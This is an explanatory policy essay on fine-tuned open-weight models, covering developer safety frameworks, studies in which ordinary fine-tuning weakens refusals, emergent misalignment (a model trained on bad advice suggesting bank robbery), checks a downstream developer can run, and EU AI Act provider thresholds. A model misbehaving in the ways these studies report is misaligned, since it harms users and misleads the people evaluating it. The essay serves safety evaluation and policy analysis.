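Meta's framework may not apply to its most recent open model, Muse Glimmer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes how Meta shrank the model from about 55 gigabytes to under 20 so that it could run on a personal computer. Meta classes a model as frontier AI if training took at least 10^26 FLOP. By the usual formula, a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach that, more than twelve times as many as Inkling was trained on.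 Meta can also class a model as frontier AI because of its dangerous abilities, for example if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models. That seems unlikely for a small model released alongside the Muse Spark line.

If Muse Glimmer falls outside the framework, the commitment to try hostile fine-tuning before releasing weights doesn't apply to it, though Meta may have tested it this way anyway. Meta deliberately excludes less capable models, as does Microsoft, which leaves them to its broader AI governance programme. This makes sense for catastrophic risk, but small models are the ones that hobbyists and start-ups can most easily afford to modify, so the frameworks leave out a good deal of the modification that happens.

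NVIDIA's policy no longer matches its products. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company was not developing frontier models, though its existing risk process could be applied to its advanced ones. In June 2026 the company released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model whose documentation describes it as "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). The earlier statement may have been correct in August 2025, since NVIDIA says it began developing the model that December. NVIDIA releases training data and recipes for the Nemotron family as well as weights. The data and recipes help people modify the models and give anyone checking a derivative much more information than the weights alone.

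The French developer Mistral appears to make those who build its open-weight model Mistral Medium 3.5 into products primarily responsible for safety measures suited to their application. This reading of the model's documentation comes from *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. ConductAtlas inferred it from context and gives it medium confidence, so it is weaker evidence than a quotation from Mistral would be. The division of responsibility is reasonable for a clinic's chatbot, because the clinic, unlike Mistral, knows its patients. It doesn't help when someone downloads the model to misuse it, because that person won't add safety measures.

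The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Mistral last on safety and gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. The grades cover much more than modified versions, but Mistral and DeepSeek publish open weights, so other people can freely change their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the 2026 revisions, lists twelve developers with published policies, but not Mistral or any developer from mainland China. The framework that Z.AI later co-wrote with Concordia AI, with its call for worst-case testing, partly fills this gap.

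### How much a developer can foresee

Developers can fairly argue that they can't foresee everything people will do with their models. Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that there will always be "unknown unknowns". If a developer had to approve each derivative, it would need reviewers and a way to stop people who already have the files. It would also gain a veto over thousands of smaller developers. Fortune reports that Mark Zuckerberg argues for open models on the grounds that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and such a veto would work against that goal.

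The reply is that release is the last point at which anyone controls the weights. A can find out that a small amount of fine-tuning removes its model's refusals without knowing about the clinic, and it can test how much biology an expert team could add without predicting C's merged model. Individual derivatives are unpredictable, but many methods for making them are well known and cheap to try. Meta accepts this when it promises to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities before publishing the weights.

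This reply is strongest for the catastrophic risks that the frameworks cover, because the original developer usually has the money, specialists and knowledge of the training data to test for them. It is weaker for harms that depend on how a model is used. For example, a hospital can discover that a model gives the wrong dose for a child, which A would probably never think to test for.

It also leaves A with a hard choice when A can't confidently estimate the upper limit. A can keep the model closed, let vetted partners test it first, as Z.AI did, or publish it and leave everyone else with the uncertainty. If A publishes and a dangerous derivative appears a year later, revising the safety report won't change the copies already downloaded. The revised report could still warn the hubs and hosting companies that offer the derivative, and modifiers about to build on the same weights, but A first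 has to learn that the derivative exists.

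## Checking whether a fine-tuned model still behaves as the assessed one

The maker of a derivative knows about it before anyone else. Before publishing the clinic model, Developer B needs to find out whether A's safety judgment still holds for it. B can test the actual weights, whereas A could only estimate what modifiers might produce. A's weights are public, so B can also ask both models the same questions and compare the answers.

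### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Training on medical text may weaken the model's refusals as well as change its medical answers, which B might not expect. Qi and colleagues reported this side effect of harmless data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), and found it smaller than the effect of harmful examples. The models they tested are long out of date, but the effect has appeared in many newer ones, to widely varying degrees.

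In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of 14,624 everyday questions and answers. They gave each version 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. For every combination of model and data, the fine-tuned model complied more often than the original. The researchers also repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% of the requests in one run to 82% in another.

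They also replaced the answers in the training data with answers that Llama had written itself. The loss of safety was much smaller, even though the number of examples stayed the same. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from the act of training.

B's situation is closer to the one in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, in which Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models for healthcare, law and finance. The training data was 9,502 exam and research questions for healthcare and 15,000 examples each for law and finance. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse, averaged over three runs.

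| Model | Original | After healthcare data | After legal data | After finance data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama never refused, so fine-tuning could not weaken its refusals. Healthcare data did the most harm to the two models that did refuse, but even those increases are modest. Medical training also made Gemma less truthful. Its score fell from 0.53 to 0.46 on a test of questions that models often answer fluently but falsely, which may be the more serious loss for a clinic. Llama's score on the same test rose slightly after legal and finance training.

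The first version of Paramkusham's study reported that Llama's failures to refuse rose from 13% to 70% after legal training. The scoring program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals typed with a curly one. The corrected figure is the 10.2% in the table. A developer relying on the faulty score might have rejected a good model.

Scoring can also go wrong when a model's replies are meaningless. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions replied with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Where the answers made sense, safety generally got worse during the first one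 or two passes through the data and then improved. Only the smallest model ended up less safe on average.

Comparisons of real medical models with their parents give mixed results too. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, includes two medical models built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The smaller one scored 4.50 for safety against its parent's 5.60, and the larger one 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning improved safety in UltraMedical but reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

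*SafeGene* (2026), a wider survey of five model families, found that the average success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from 32% to 40% after fine-tuning for a task. Another, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), found no consistent direction of change across the lighter methods of fine-tuning, such as LoRA. B should be prepared for its model to refuse fewer harmful requests, but published averages don't show whether that has happened.

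### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad material in one narrow field can also make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health. They generated 6,000 questions per field with matching wrong answers, and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts from the earlier work. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

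Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. In health, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, which is 1,500 examples. Even at a generous 500 tokens each, those would come to 750,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of what B trains on. (The proportion of bad data matters as well as the amount, so 1,500 errors scattered through B's billion tokens might do nothing.)

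Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains and sarcastic ones. Training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes the model write like such a character, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour. To test this, they looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that became stronger after the bad training. Directly strengthening one of these patterns, which they call the "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The pattern was already noticeably stronger when 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's answers to the 44 prompts still showed no misalignment.

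It is uncertain how often this happens outside experiments. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data, and only one became significantly misaligned, on 18% of answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but synthetic questions and answers based on them did. B therefore probably has more to worry about if it trained on unchecked clinic dialogues written by another model than if it trained on medical textbooks.

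The effect may also be harder to reverse than early work suggested. Wang and colleagues used fewer than 200 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, which they had trained on risky financial advice. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

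For B, the more useful result from Rao and colleagues is that a standard set of harmful requests gave no strong signal when they ran it on the misaligned models. An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions, but its response to harmful requests may hardly change, so a refusal test can miss the problem entirely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is uneven across questions. A handful of innocent questions may therefore miss it as well.

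### Measuring the change in capabilities

A regulator would like a more general measure of how far a model has moved from the original. In October 2025 the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts to inform the AI Act. One of them, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), examines when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. It treats behaviour as one factor among several. The study is advice to the Commission, which has not adopted it as its own position.

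The measure they prefer compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult the tasks are that it can manage. The distance between the original model $o$ and the altered model $a$ is the sum of the changes, ignoring their direction:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here $C_{o,i}$ is the original's level in domain $i$, and $n$ is the number of domains. With invented levels for A's and B's models, the calculation looks like this:

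| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| B's model | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Size of change | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The distance is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a plain sum because it adds up properly over a series of modifications. Suppose someone fine-tunes B's model again, and its level in domain 3 drops by 0.2. The new model is 0.2 away from B's and 0.8 away from A's, which is 0.6 + 0.2. If the measure were the largest single change, the distance from A's model would stay at 0.3 despite the second modification. Distances add up this way only when later changes affect other domains or continue in the same direction. If the second modifier undid B's work, the distance from A's model would shrink, as it should.

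A drawback is that improvements and losses count equally. A model that is 0.6 better at reasoning is as far from the original as one that is 0.6 worse, though a safety assessor would probably worry about the two for different reasons.

### Comparing individual answers

Their other measure looks at whether two models give the same answers to the same questions. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two good models agree often just by both being right. If two unrelated models each get 90% of questions right, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

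$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose A's and B's models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 14, and on the other 12 only one of them is right. Observed agreement is 0.88. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so

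$$k = \frac{0.88 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.63.$$

The two models have the same accuracy, and their capability profiles will be identical if they also do equally well at each level of difficulty. But B's model now gets six questions wrong that A's got right, which would matter to a clinic if those questions are about drug interactions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a refined version called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). CAPA has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. To see the effect of the first change, suppose the questions have four options, both models are completely sure of their answers, and they choose the same wrong option on only 9 of the 14 questions they both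 get wrong. Observed agreement falls to 0.83. Expected agreement falls to about 0.65, because two unrelated models that are both wrong would pick the same option only a third of the time. The score is now about 0.51.

Because this method uses probabilities, a model that gives one option 60% and another 40% scores only 0.52 against itself (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). B should therefore first score A's model against itself and use the result, instead of 1, as the reference point.

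Pacchiardi and colleagues favour comparing profiles over individual answers when deciding whether a general-purpose model is new. Profiles reflect performance across many tasks, depend less on the choice of test, and can reuse evaluations that would also help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Comparing individual answers would need either a narrow set of questions, which can't represent overall behaviour, or an impractically large one. They accept that a profile may miss a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. B's clinic model could easily be one of these, so individual answers are more useful to B than to a regulator.

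### The same abilities, different behaviour

Suppose B gives both models 200 harmful requests. A's model refuses 190 of them and B's refuses 80. The distance between their capability profiles is still 0.6, because the profiles don't record refusals. CAPA wouldn't detect the change either if it were computed only on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge.

This collapse is invented and much larger than anything in Paramkusham's table, but *DataShield* (2026) describes a smaller change of the same kind. After harmless fine-tuning, the models in that study were more inclined to comply, although their internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

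Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, may change and alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh a loss of refusals against a gain in reasoning, since the two have no natural common scale.

They also set no threshold for either measure. They regard that as a policy decision that needs data they didn't have on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. So B can calculate that its model is 0.6 away from A's, but can't tell whether that is a large difference.

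Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could limit how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a general-purpose model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. If A could show such a limit, it could settle the question before release. The AI Act has a similar idea for high-risk systems that keep learning in use, where changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

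The experiments support their doubt. In one part of Paramkusham's study, Gemma was trained on finance data mixed with general assistant dialogues meant to preserve its safety. Three runs of the same recipe produced models that failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the harmful requests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider stand-ins for behaviour that are easier to measure, such as the cost of a modification or the amount of data and computing it used. (The Commission's one-third rule relies on a stand-in of this kind.) To test them, they propose applying one method, such as LoRA, at different strengths to several models and measuring how far each model's profile moves. A limit on computing would make sense only if computing predicted that movement well. The early evidence on refusals isn't encouraging, since Fraser and colleagues got very different results from the same number of examples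 when they changed only who wrote the answers.

### What B can check, and in what order

B can do most of the useful checks itself, and human time will usually cost more than computing. It makes sense for B to start with the checks whose failure would make the later ones pointless.

1. **Read some of the training data.** If 5% of the examples are wrong, a clinician who reads 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of coming across at least one. This takes perhaps a day. It is most worthwhile when another model wrote the answers, and the clinician should look for plausible mistakes as well as absurd ones.

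2. **Check that the model makes sense.** B should run its clinic tasks and some everyday questions on both models and read the replies. This takes a few hours, and it prevents the mistake that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, where an automatic judge took gibberish for danger.

3. **Compare refusals.** B can put 200 harmful requests to each model five times, with identical settings. At 300 tokens per answer, that is 600,000 tokens. With no training involved, the test needs only about 8.4 × 10^16 FLOP, one five-thousandth of what B spent on fine-tuning. Reading 200 of the answers at a minute each adds a little over three hours, and would show up an error like the one with the apostrophes.

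4. **Ask innocent questions.** This is the check for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, answered 25 times by each model, come to 2,200 answers, so the computing cost is about the same as for refusals. B will probably use another model to grade them, and should pick one unrelated to A's. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B rated its small relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, which was in fact the more accurate of the two.

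5. **Test the dangers of the clinic itself.** Clinicians have to write these cases, for example a child's dose or a patient who leaves out an allergy, and then judge the answers. This is likely to be B's largest expense. The cases should run over several turns, since some medical models in *JMedEthicBench* had very low safety scores by the third turn.

6. **Compare profiles and individual answers.** Pacchiardi and colleagues expect measuring behavioural change to be "moderately burdensome". Without a threshold the result can't pass or fail the model, so this comes last, but a large shift in a field B never meant to touch is a reason to investigate.

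B has to run these checks on the exact file it will publish, since another run of the same recipe may produce a model that behaves differently. If clinics will use a quantised copy, B should test that copy too. B also has to repeat the checks after any repair. When Paramkusham trained Gemma only on the assistant dialogues meant to make it safer, the share of cases where it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, probably because most of those dialogues were examples of being helpful.

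Dangerous abilities are much harder for B to assess. B can run public tests of biology or hacking on both models, but A may have used unpublished questions and outside specialists that a start-up can't afford. B also doesn't know how close A's model came to A's limit, so it can't tell whether a small rise in dangerous abilities would put its own version over.

B also can't see A's training data. Suppose A removed documents about dangerous viruses before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their experiments. B's medical texts might include virology and restore some of that knowledge, and B would have no reason to suspect that this mattered. With little effort, A could tell modifiers which subjects it filtered out and publish its test settings and its model's answer to each question. Where the test questions are too sensitive to publish, A could offer to run them on B's model.

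## Deciding who is the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, so to find out whether the law requires it to run any of these checks, B first has to work out whether fine-tuning A's model made it a provider. The provider is normally the developer, but one could say either that B developed the clinic model or that A developed it and B adjusted it.

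Two of the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, address modified models. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. According to recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can turn it into a new one. Under recital 109, a modifier's duties should cover only the modification. For example, the modifier could add details of the new training data to the original documentation. Neither recital specifies how much a model must change to count as new.

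In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission started from the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after an important overhaul. It concluded that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider only if the modification causes a "significant change" in how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it carries. The Commission's compute criteria are a shortcut for applying this test. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

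### A third of the original compute

Under the Commission's one-third rule, a modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this only an "indicative criterion" and says that each case always requires an individual assessment. A modifier could therefore, in principle, stay far below a third and still become a provider, for instance by making a model much better at hacking.

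The European Commission states the rule more rigidly in its FAQ than in the guidelines themselves, writing that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A start-up below that threshold that read only the FAQ would conclude that it was not a provider, but under the guidelines this is only probable.

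Developer B is nowhere near the line. It used 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.007% of A's 6.3 × 10^24. A third of A's compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and to use that much B would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many as it did. The usual formula shows why the figure is so large. If the model has $P$ parameters, and A trained it on $D$ tokens and B on $d$, then

$$\frac{\text{B's compute}}{\text{A's compute}} = \frac{6 \times P \times d}{6 \times P \times D} = \frac{d}{D}.$$

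When someone fine-tunes a dense model in full, the size of the model cancels out, so the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The threshold is even harder to reach with an adapter. Because the original weights stay frozen, the training program can skip about a third of the operations for each token, and B would need roughly 7.5 trillion tokens.

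All this assumes that B knows A's compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The lower fallback would cut B's threshold by a factor of about 63, to 79 billion tokens. B would still be well under it, but a firm that trained on more data might not be. For example, training A's model on 100 billion tokens of medical literature would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute A used. Whether a company that did this became a provider could depend on what A had disclosed. If A had published its token count, the company would be far below the threshold. If A had kept the count secret and there was no other way to estimate it, the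 company would be over the threshold and probably a provider.

A doesn't have to tell B how much compute it used to train the model. In its FAQ, the Commission lists computational resources among the things a provider must document for the authorities, but not among those it must pass on to companies building on the model. Providers of free and open-source models outside the systemic-risk class are exempt from both kinds of documentation. B can count the parameters in the file it downloaded, but the file doesn't include the number of training tokens.

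Contracts might help with closed models. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), expects original providers to consider new licence terms about modifications, for example to have performance information disclosed. A customer with some bargaining power could ask for the compute figure in return. B can't do this, because B downloaded A's weights under a standard licence and has nobody to negotiate with.

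### Why a third, and why a share

The Commission gives a reason for each kind of duty. A change that takes this much compute may matter to authorities and to companies building on the model, which justifies requiring documentation. It probably also uses a lot of data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. And if the original model carries systemic risk, its developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect that risk, so the modifier should assess it.

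The Commission initially planned to use fixed compute thresholds rather than a share. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, published a consultation in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed thresholds of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk. B would have crossed the lower threshold after training on about 7 billion tokens, but the final text raised B's threshold about 700-fold.

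A fixed compute threshold is harder on people who modify large models. Training A's model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would have been over the draft threshold, but training a model a tenth the size on the same number of tokens takes only a tenth as much compute. The Commission wanted to treat models equally whatever their number of parameters, and a threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute does that.

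The one-third compute threshold can treat similar modifications differently, as two of the Commission's worked examples show. A modifier would reach it after 1.1 trillion tokens with a model that has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, but only after 12 trillion with a model that has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. It's hard to see why training on 5 trillion tokens of new text should count as a significant change to the first model but not to the second.

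### What a new provider has to do

If B did count as a provider, its duties would be fairly light. It would have to document the modification for the authorities and for companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data it added. If it were outside the EU, it would also need to appoint a representative there. B could probably avoid having to provide the documentation or appoint a representative by publishing its weights under a free and open-source licence, as long as it didn't charge for the model and A's licence imposed no restrictions that B had to pass on.

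None of this would require B to check whether its model still refuses harmful requests. Technical documentation covers the testing a provider has done, but the Act's express duty to evaluate a model and reduce its risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

Exceeding the threshold has much larger consequences for those models. Suppose a company modifies Inkling, whose training compute is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula, and assume that Inkling is in the systemic-risk class. If the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission presumes that the modified model is in that class too. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. The AI Office had stated in its draft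 that such a company must redo the risk assessment, using whatever it can find out about the original model.

The company could argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so doesn't belong in the class. It would have to provide the evidence, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has the risk they are meant to control. If the model were below the threshold, the company would normally have none of these duties.

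Who counts as a provider can also depend on factors other than the amount of compute. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who modified it. Control of the weights may be an important factor, which usually suggests that the developer did. A hobbyist who shares a model outside any commercial activity isn't placing it on the market, even if thousands of people download it.

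A European company can also become a provider without changing a model's weights. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. The limit on modification wouldn't exempt this company, because it hasn't modified anything.

### Counting the compute

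An annex to the Commission's guidelines explains how to count training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the count includes only the operations that directly contribute to changing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has reached that class, it includes all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, which the Act calls the cumulative amount. In the July text, the one-third criterion is in paragraph 63 and the definition of training compute is in paragraph 118, but some of the cross-references point to other paragraphs.

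| Included in the cumulative count | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests, including deliberate attacks on the model |
| Generating private training data, including data later thrown away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the model starts from or merges | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
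| | Experiments that only taught the developers something |

The wide and narrow counts can differ greatly for a modifier who trains on machine-written text. Suppose B had another model of 70 billion parameters write 10 billion tokens of clinic dialogue, and kept the best billion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would take 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times as much as the fine-tuning. The wide count includes all of it, and the narrow count, which applies to B, probably includes none.

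It is less clear how to apply the narrow count to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and a training program adjusts the weights according to how well they score. Generating the answers can take more compute than adjusting the weights. It is debatable whether generating them contributes "directly", and the Commission doesn't mention the case.

The Commission allows a 30% error in compute estimates if developers write down their assumptions, which makes the one-third threshold rather imprecise. An acceptable estimate for A's model could range from 4.8 × 10^24 to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so a third of it could range from 1.6 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who used 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore honestly place itself above or below the threshold.

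### Modifications that stay under the line

A company can train an existing model past the systemic-risk threshold without becoming a provider, because the cumulative count includes the compute behind the original weights. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The company isn't a provider under the one-third rule, because it added only 22% of the original compute. But the cumulative total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

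If the original developer had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on the full duties, because everything a provider does to its own model counts as part of that model's lifecycle. When an outsider does the training, the result is a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk but for which nobody is clearly responsible. The original developer never had to assess systemic risk, and the training compute for its own model is still only 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

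The AI Office had foreseen this and included a second condition in the April draft. A modifier who pushed the total training compute over 10^25, and who knew or should have known the original figure, would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office explained that otherwise no one would have assessed that risk. The Commission dropped the condition from the July text, where it gives no reason for doing so. The condition was flawed, though, because a company adding only 2% to the compute of a model at 9.9 × 10^24 would have taken on the full duties.

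The Commission could still treat the company in the 9-plus-2 case as the provider by arguing that moving a model over the Act's threshold is a significant change in systemic risk, even if the modification does not meet the indicative criterion. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of compute, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, so the Commission would still have to decide who that was.

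A series of modifiers can produce the same result more gradually. In this invented example, three companies each add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to A's model, one after another. Compute figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| | Compute in the model received | Compute added | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 29% | 8.1 |
| Company 2 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 22% | 9.9 |
| Company 3 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 18% | 11.7 |

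No company reaches a third, even if each compares itself with A's original model, which would make every share 29%. Together they have added 86% of A's compute and brought the total past 10^25 FLOP. A single company that made all three modifications would clearly be a provider. The Commission has no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies, and the third company may not know what the first did.

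Such chains are expensive and probably still rare. If a common training chip runs at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes, each company would need about a million hours of chip time, which would cost $2 million at $2 an hour. Most chains on model hubs cost much less. A hundred successive fine-tunes the size of B's would add only 0.7% to A's compute, though the final model might behave quite differently. A measure of behaviour, such as the capability profiles that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed, could detect such a change.

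### Whether the line is too high

The best argument for a high compute threshold is that people can check it. Most modifiers can estimate their compute in an afternoon, whereas a test based on behaviour would need agreed measurements and thresholds, which do not exist. In its draft, the AI Office judged benchmarks too immature to decide reliably even whether a model is general-purpose. Presenting the rules, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of them, said legal certainty would help everyone "from start-ups to major developers", as reported in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

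The number of modifiers is another reason for the present threshold. If every fine-tuned version on the hubs made someone a provider, small firms would spend money on lawyers and the AI Office would receive far more documents than it could read, mostly about models no more dangerous than the ones they were built from. A company that crosses the threshold has usually spent millions on computing, so it can afford to document its model and, where necessary, test it.

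Compute measures how much work a modifier did, but a dangerous change may take very little compute. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, and even the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a million-dollar budget, would have used less than a third of the original chip time. An attacker like that would ignore EU paperwork anyway. But METR's biology start-up might have the same budget and good intentions, and the one-third rule would not cover it either.

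The Commission's reasoning about systemic risk also has a weak point. It argues that the original developer can't foresee the effects of a modification above the one-third threshold, which implies that the developer can foresee the effects of one below it. That fits badly with the doubts of the Commission's own advisers, Pacchiardi and colleagues, and with the three very different models that Paramkusham got from a single recipe. In April 2025 the AI Office assumed, without citing evidence, that no existing modification significantly changed systemic risk.

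The high threshold makes good sense for documentation and copyright, where the duties grow roughly with the amount of data and exempting small modifiers does little harm, but much less sense for systemic risk. The Commission may have to revisit the threshold anyway, since it calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and accepts that few modifications currently meet it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

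The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up could therefore be fined up to €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A modifier who becomes the provider of a new version today gets no such delay, and could have to document changes to a model that the original developer hasn't yet documented.

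The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance.

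Mondaq doesn't name the recipients, so its account doesn't show whether the AI Office counts any of them as a provider for modifying someone else's model. The set about training data is the most relevant to modifiers. A company that unknowingly became a provider by modifying a model would owe a summary of its training data even if its model was open-source, and the AI Office can easily spot a missing summary. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other people's models, any of which could alert it to an overlooked modification.

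A modification could come to light years after it was made. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October on draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts the rules, a modifier would do well to keep its compute records for ten years, along with any evidence it had about the original model when it made the modification.

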